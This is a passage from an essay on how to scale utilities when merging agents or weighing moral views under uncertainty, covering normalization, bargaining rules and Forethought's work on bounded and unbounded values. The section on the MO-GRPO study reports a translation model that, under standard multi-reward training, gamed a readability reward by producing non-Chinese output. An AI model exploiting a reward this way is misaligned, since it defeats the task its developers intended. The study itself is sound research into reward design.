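Large amounts can be rare enough to keep the average finite but still make the variance infinite. Suppose the linear party could get 2 units, 4, 8 and so on, with each amount a quarter as likely as the one before. On average it gets 3 units. But each doubling multiplies the squared amount by 4 and divides its probability by 4, so each of the infinitely many amounts adds the same quantity to the average square, and the variance is infinite. The linear party's weight is then zero, and the saturating party gets everything, as it does under range normalization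 without a limit on R. If each amount is an eighth as likely as the one before, the variance is finite.

The parties could set a limit on the amount. In the first example, raising the limit from about a million units to about a trillion increases the linear party's standard deviation only from 7.1 to 10.5. Under range normalization, the same change would make that party's weight a million times smaller. The parties could instead scale by the mean difference or the mean distance from the median, which are finite whenever the average is. Without a limit, neither measure works if the average amount is infinite too.

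### An experiment with several rewards

Developers face a similar scaling problem when they train a language model on several rewards, which are scores for different qualities of its output. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The standard version adds up the rewards before rescaling the total, so rewards that vary more have more influence.

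In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) instead divide each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them. They prove that with K uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the training signal. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 under standard GRPO and 0.71 each under MO-GRPO.

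In one experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. Another model then judged whether each translation was better than the original model's.

| | Output not in Chinese | Accuracy score | Judge's preference over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Standard GRPO | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
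| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.71 | 71.7% |

Under standard GRPO, the model learned to get high readability scores by not writing Chinese. Ichihara and colleagues then changed the readability reward to penalize output in other languages, and most of MO-GRPO's advantage disappeared. The judge preferred standard GRPO's translations 71.5 percent of the time and MO-GRPO's 74 percent. So rescaling helped mainly by reducing the effect of a badly designed reward.

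They also compared narrow scaling with a fixed scale in an English-to-Japanese task, estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once from older data. The fixed scale also prevented the model from exploiting the readability reward, and the results were only slightly worse than with rescaling in every group. They warn that fixed figures can make training unstable when new texts differ from the old ones, much as fixed weights can become outdated when the feasible set changes.

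The experiment supports the basic point that the utility with the largest spread dominates an unscaled sum. It is weaker evidence about what parties should agree to. The rewards are imperfect measures of one goal, a good translation, so an outside judge can say which scaling worked better. A merger has no such judge, and its parties can bargain, lie or walk away. Ichihara and colleagues also weight the rewards equally after rescaling, and note that this may be wrong when one reward matters more than another, as when safety matters more than style.

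*Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan safe trajectories, warns that dividing by the standard deviation can distort training when reward sizes express priorities. If every plan in a group is safe and the plans differ slightly in comfort, dividing by the small standard deviation of their rewards can make that difference count as much as a collision does in another group. Under narrow scaling, a party whose utility barely varies over the available options gains influence in the same way.

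## Whether unbounded values dominate bounded ones as resources grow: the debate since 2017

Scaling by range or variance stops a party from gaining influence just because its numbers are large. Philosophers have also studied what happens without rescaling, when a person who is unsure which moral view is right puts all the views on a common scale and averages them, weighted by credence (the person's confidence in each view). Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, showed that one family of views decides certain choices once populations are large enough, even if the person thinks those views are probably wrong.

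### The limit result

The total view in population ethics measures a population's value by the sum of everyone's well-being, and the average view measures it by the mean. Weighting the two views by credence gives a definite answer only once both are on the same scale.

Greaves and Ord therefore assume that a common scale exists and doesn't change with population size. They also consider only views that assign numbers to outcomes, compare any two outcomes without cycles, and don't make an outcome's value depend on which outcome is actual.

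In their simplest case, we can add one person whose life is worth living but below the average. On the total view, a person with well-being b always adds b. On the average view, adding that person to n people with an average of a changes the value by (b − a)/(n + 1), a loss that shrinks toward zero as n grows. With a credence of p in the total view and q in the average view, adding the person is an improvement if

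p·b > q·(a − b)/(n + 1).

This is true for any p above zero once n is large enough. If p is only 1 percent, q is 99 percent, a is 50 and b is 25, it takes 99 existing people.

The same result holds for a policy that makes people today slightly better off but could cause extinction, and for sacrifices people make today so that others can settle distant planets. As the possible future population grows, the stakes grow without limit on the total view but never exceed a fixed amount on the rival views that favor the other option. These rivals include views that count only people alive now and views on which each extra person adds less than the one before. Philosophers designed the latter to agree with the total view about small populations and with the average view about large ones. A person who averages the total and average views by credence instead ends up following the average view for small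 populations and the total view for large ones.

Strictly speaking, the view that dominates is a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's well-being before adding up the results. The total view is the special case where this amount is zero. A 40 percent credence in the total view and a 10 percent credence in a view that subtracts α together have the same effect as a 50 percent credence in a view that subtracts α/5. If future lives would be mediocre, a larger population might be worse according to the dominant view.

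Here, one value dominates another when it decides the agent's choice, even though the weights stay fixed. A merged agent has the same problem when it can't split the gains between the parties. Suppose the saturating party's weight, k, is 4, and a project would use up that party's one unit to produce n units that only the linear party can use. The saturating party's loss counts as 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the agent goes ahead if n is more than 2. A higher k raises that threshold, but no finite k protects the saturating party from every project.

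### Whether real populations are large enough

To see whether this would happen in practice, Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a view that counts only existing people. They assume that helping someone who already exists has the same value on both views. If 7 billion people live in each century for a million years, there will be 70 trillion future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is then worth 700 million lives on the total view. Suppose this reduces the lifetime well-being of everyone alive today by 0.1 percent, a loss equivalent to 7 million lives. The total view includes this loss too, so the net gain on that view is 99 times the loss on the other. The total view therefore determines the choice if the person's credence in it is more than about 1 percent of their credence in the other view. In an example about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of gain to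 loss is 100 million.

Both ratios depend on the assumption about existing people. Greaves and Ord find that range or variance normalization makes domination harder, but still possible under some versions. They leave open whether it would happen at realistic population sizes.

Greaves and Ord also accept that some readers will take the result as a reason not to average views by credence. The result resembles the case of a mugger who promises unlimited rewards for your wallet, where multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff leads to a bad decision. Greaves and Ord think their practical cases are more like insuring a house, because an honest inquirer should probably give the total view and related views a credence of at least 1 percent.

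### Bargaining between moral views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, instead treat moral views as parties that bargain under Nash's rule. To give likelier views more influence, they raise each view's gain over the disagreement point to the power of its credence before multiplying. With two views, the person chooses the option that maximizes

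(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

As with Nash's original rule, rescaling a view's numbers doesn't change the choice. Suppose there are only two options, the views disagree about which is better, and each view gets its worse option if bargaining fails. The solution is a lottery in which each view's preferred option has a probability equal to the credence in that view. If a total view has 1 percent credence, its preferred option has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, however large the population is.

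This protection depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if two moral views fail to agree, and there is no fact about what that outcome would be. Suppose each view prefers its favorite option by 1 unit. Suppose also that disagreement is 200 units worse than the less preferred option for the view with 99 percent credence, but only as bad as the less preferred option for the view with 1 percent credence. The rule then picks the unlikely view's favorite outright, because disagreement would be so much worse for the likely view.

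The rule also doesn't stop a linear view from taking most of a resource that can be divided. Let p be the credence in a linear view, with the rest in a saturating view, and suppose that disagreement leaves both with nothing. The saturating view then gets y units, where

p·y² + y = (1 − p)·R.

The table shows the results for a linear view with only 1 percent credence.

| R | Linear view gets | Linear view's share | Saturating view's satisfaction |
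|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 4% | 99.0% |
| 99 | 38 | 38% | 99.4% |
| 9,999 | 9,053 | 91% | 99.9% |

By share, the linear view ends up dominating even though its credence stays at 1 percent. By satisfaction, the saturating view loses almost nothing.

### Issues settled separately or together

In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny has equal credence in a total utilitarian view and a common-sense view. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reduce the risk of extinction or to help homeless people. Each cell gives the value on the utilitarian view, then on the common-sense view.

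| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the views bargain over each choice separately, Jenny flips a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 for both views. If they bargain over both choices together, she reduces extinction risk and lets two die, which is worth 9 to each view. Each view concedes the choice that matters less to it. So the model accounts for stakes, but only by comparing one choice with another within the same view.

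Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining. A person can't settle a whole lifetime of decisions at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Adding utilities on a fixed scale avoids the problem when the issues don't affect each other, as is the case here. With the numbers in the table, the sum favors the same two actions whether Jenny considers the choices separately or together. Merging agents that want to use Nash's rule therefore have a reason to settle as much as possible in a single bargain.

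The 2019 draft tentatively concludes that bargaining is worse than at least one version of averaging by credence, but the published version concludes that bargaining is neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

### Resources in proportion to credence

Many donors who are unsure between causes like to split their money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule can recommend splitting even when both views are linear, but it rates a lottery for the whole sum just as highly. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give splitting a firmer basis by changing what happens if the views make no deal. Each view then spends its own share of the person's resources as it likes, and that share equals the credence in the view. Starting from these shares, the views make trades that benefit both, and Nash's rule selects among the possible trades.

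In one case, Jane has equal credence in a view that favors more births and a view that favors fewer. Giving all her money to a fertility charity is worth 10 on the first view and −10 on the second, and giving it all to a contraception charity is worth the reverse. Giving it all to a malaria charity is worth 3 on both. If half the money is allotted to each view and goes to that view's top charity, the effects cancel and the result is worth 0 on both views, so a bargain between them gives everything to the malaria charity.

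Changing the disagreement point leaves a linear view with 1 percent credence owning 100 of the 9,999 units, instead of getting 9,053. With one resource and a known total, no trade can help both the linear and saturating views, so the linear view's share stays at 1 percent however much R grows. The saturating view keeps thousands of units that hardly benefit it.

Uncertainty about R makes trade possible again, as it did between Tom and Eve. Suppose the views have equal credence and R is equally likely to be 3 or 99. Without a trade, each view gets half of the resources in either case. Nash's rule instead gives the saturating view all 3 units if R is 3 and 16 units if R is 99. The linear view gets the other 83 units if R is 99, which is 84 percent of the resources. Its expected amount rises from 25.5 units to 41.5, and the saturating view's expected utility rises from 0.79 to 0.85.

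Some choices can't be split, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest holding a lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals its credence, and allowing trades between views before the draw. Alternatively, the person choosing can take the action most likely to win the lottery. An unlikely view would then often lose such choices unless it had something to trade.

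They also answer the objection about Jenny. They argue that a person's options are the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both of her actions at once, so she should treat them as a single choice. By this standard, a merged agent that can plan further ahead than a person should bargain over more issues at once.

### Whether normalization cures domination by extreme stakes

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) examines whether people can average views by credence without letting very unlikely views determine the result. Suppose a moderate view with a credence of 0.99999 assigns option A a value of 10 and option B a value of 5, while an extreme view with a credence of 0.00001 assigns A a value of 5 and B a value of 1,000,000. The expected values are about 10 for A and 15 for B, so averaging favors B, the option ranked higher by the extreme view.

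A person can reasonably give some credence to an unbounded moral view, so requiring every view to be bounded doesn't help. We could instead apply a bounded function to all the numbers before averaging them. If no option can count for more than 100, the moderate view wins in this example. But then a view with 100,000 at stake has no more influence than one with 10,000. A person may also be unsure whether to apply the bound, and if they settle the question by expected value too, the extreme view can dominate again.

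Normalization prevents domination, but Baker argues that it also prevents views from having more influence when more is at stake. Suppose someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and in Dudeism, a religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should devote much more effort to helping others than to bowling, but normalization gives the two views equal influence.

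Baker calls normalized averaging "entirely insensitive" to intuitive differences in stakes. That is true of narrow scaling, which rescales for every choice. Under broad scaling, a view can still treat some decisions as more important than others, but it can't assign higher stakes to everything than other views do. This may be a loss for someone looking for moral truth, but it isn't for merging parties, because their units are arbitrary.

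Normalization doesn't prevent the linear party from taking a dominant share of the resources either. Under range normalization, that share rises from 67 to 99 percent as R grows from 3 to 9,999, even though the party's weight falls.

### Bounded views that act linearly

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, asks how many possible futures would be nearly as good as the best one humanity could achieve. On an unbounded linear view, very few would be, because a civilization that fills only the Milky Way misses almost all of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. A bounded view may be easier to satisfy, depending on what the bound applies to.

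The most natural bounded view caps the value of the whole universe. If the universe is vast and contains many other civilizations, humanity can change that value only slightly. Any smooth value function is almost linear over such a small range, so this view leads to nearly the same choices as a linear one.

The saturating party can show how much this matters. Suppose it cares about all the units in the universe that serve its goals, and 999,999 of them already exist outside the merged agent's control. Its gain from y more units is then proportional to

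y/(1,000,000 + y).

The value of an extra unit to this party falls by only 2 percent over the merged agent's 9,999 units. If neither party gets any of those units when they fail to agree, Nash's rule gives this party 4,987 of them, compared with 99 when it cares only about what the agent gives it. With fixed weights, raising this party's relative weight by about 2 percent can increase its allocation from no units to all of them.

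Other bounded views apply the bound only to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these views have serious problems. For example, such a view can favor one option even when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. These problems matter less for merging agents, which may have such goals whether or not philosophers would defend them.

A bounded party may still be hard to satisfy. Suppose its utility is g/(1+g) − b/(1+b), where g is the number of star systems full of good things and b the number full of bad things. With 10²² good systems and one bad one, its utility is only about 1/2. If the party instead subtracts b from g before applying the bound, its utility is almost 1. So a bounded party is easy to satisfy only if the bound is low, applies to what the agent itself does, and allows good things to make up for bad ones.

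### The size of the universe

Range normalization has a further problem when people learn that the range of possible outcomes is larger than they thought. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had believed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that anyone who scaled moral views by the gap between the best and worst feasible futures would then have had to cut an unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of its previous value. They consider this absurd, because a choice whose effects are already known shouldn't depend on discoveries about distant galaxies.

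Suppose a choice would give the linear party 10 units and lower the saturating party's utility by 5 percent of its range. If R is 99, the 10 units are about 10 percent of the linear party's range, so the merged agent gives it the units. If R turns out to be a billion times larger, they are about a ten-billionth of its range, and the agent refuses. But the linear party's share of a divisible resource still rises with R, so the objection concerns its weight in choices of a fixed size. Repeated bargaining under Nash's rule gives these two parties the same weights and so has the same problem, which fixed weights avoid.

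In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that unbounded views might deserve little weight, because in a deal like Tom and Eve's their holders would have traded most of their influence over a world like ours for control of worlds where far more value is possible. Under such a deal, learning that the universe is larger would tend to increase the influence of unbounded views, while range normalization reduces it.

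### A safe option and an ambitious one

MacAskill and Moorhouse also show how much the choice of scale matters when three views have equal credence. In the table, "common-sense utopia" means a future with a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, limited to our solar system.

| View | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
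| Bounded above and below | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

A safe option has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An ambitious option has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst future.

The first method leaves the numbers unchanged, so the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views. The safe option averages 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. The view bounded only above decides the result, because on that view a 10 percent chance of the worst future contributes −1,000.

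The second method compares the views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, so we multiply the unbounded view's numbers by 10,000 to match the other view's. Good futures seem to have the same value on the two bounded views, so their numbers stay the same. The safe option now averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667, so this time the unbounded view determines the choice.

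With variance normalization, Forethought finds that the safe option scores only slightly higher than the ambitious one. This ranking depends on the distribution of outcomes. If the four outcomes in the table count equally, the ambitious option scores higher, by 0.46 to 0.35.

In this example, a view dominates if it has nearly all the effective weight, and either a bounded or an unbounded view can dominate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the more plausible methods give unbounded views more weight in choices between futures that are better than extinction.

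### Whether wealth flows to the slowest-saturating preferences

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers how people with different values might divide the resources of space. It argues that if people decide deliberately how to use those resources, most of them will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. For example, someone who cares mainly about their own comfort and a little about helping strangers might spend almost everything on strangers after becoming a billion times richer, because extra comfort would hardly matter.

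This claim is about shares, and for one person with fixed preferences it follows from the sharing rule for fixed weights. But preferences that saturate slowly need not be altruistic. Some people might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or more copies of themselves.

Evidence from today's rich is weak but not encouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This figure may understate their eventual giving, since they could donate more later. They may also still have selfish wants that more money can satisfy.

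The claim that unbounded values dominate as resources grow is less secure when different people own the resources. An owner who is nearly satisfied can still keep a galaxy. It changes hands only if the owner trades it, gives it away, or loses it. Patient people may also come to own more over time because they save more, but this won't help them if others have already made the most important decisions.

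### What linear and saturating views can trade

In Forethought's example of a good trade, one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants as much total well-being as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, the second dominates in its share of resources, but both get nearly everything they want.

Such a deal requires each group to have something the other values more. Suppose each group starts with half of the Milky Way and half of the other galaxies, and the first cares only about the Milky Way. It can trade its 10 billion distant galaxies for the other half of the Milky Way, and both groups gain enormously. If the first group valued every galaxy equally, even with steeply diminishing returns, it would have no reason to give up billions of galaxies for half of one. Trade would then require some other difference between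 the groups, such as in their patience or attitudes to risk.

Linear views gain less from trading with each other. If two of them favor different uses of the same matter, each unit one gains is a unit the other loses. Both can gain only if one use of the matter serves both goals well enough. Suppose they start with equal shares. Separate use gives each 50 percent of the value it would get from using everything for its own goal, so a mixed use that gives each 60 percent is better for both. Forethought thinks such mixtures will be rare, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific. If they are rare, how well a linear view does will depend mostly on its starting share.

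Bargaining can reverse the usual worry about unbounded values by leaving a party with bounded values far more satisfied than the unbounded parties, even when they control almost all the resources. If ten linear parties with different goals bargain with one saturating party over 9,999 units, and everyone gets nothing without a deal, Nash's rule gives the saturating party 31 units. That is only 0.3 percent of the total, but it makes the party 97 percent satisfied. Each linear party gets 997 units and is 10 percent satisfied.

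Threats could spoil this for bounded views. A party might threaten to create something that another party hates, and sometimes carry out the threat. If the second party's utility counts good and bad things separately, even a few executed threats could cancel most of its gains. Forethought concludes that if people can prevent such threats, trade could lead to a mostly great future by the standards of most views, but probably not by those of linear views.

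### Bargaining before and after people become rich

Forethought also argues that Nash's rule can give different results depending on whether people bargain before or after they become rich. Some people badly want a few basic goods and care slightly, but steadily, about everything beyond them. If they bargain while poor, they may settle for the basics. Once they have the basics, only their steady desire for more remains, and a small share no longer satisfies it.

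Suppose such a party gets a utility of 1 from its first unit and 0.0001 from each unit after that. It bargains with a linear party over 10,000 units, and neither owns anything yet. Nash's rule gives it 1 unit. If it already has that unit, the parties bargain over the other 9,999, which neither will get without a deal. Both parties' utilities are linear over those units, so they split them equally. The first party ends up with about 5,000 units instead of 1, and the linear party's share falls from 99.99 percent to about 50 percent.

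The saturating party also does better by waiting, though its utility never becomes exactly linear. If it starts with nothing, Nash's rule gives it 99 of 9,999 units. If it already owns 99 units, it gets 905 of another 9,999. It would therefore prefer to bargain over distant resources after securing what it needs most, while the linear party would prefer one bargain over everything at the start.
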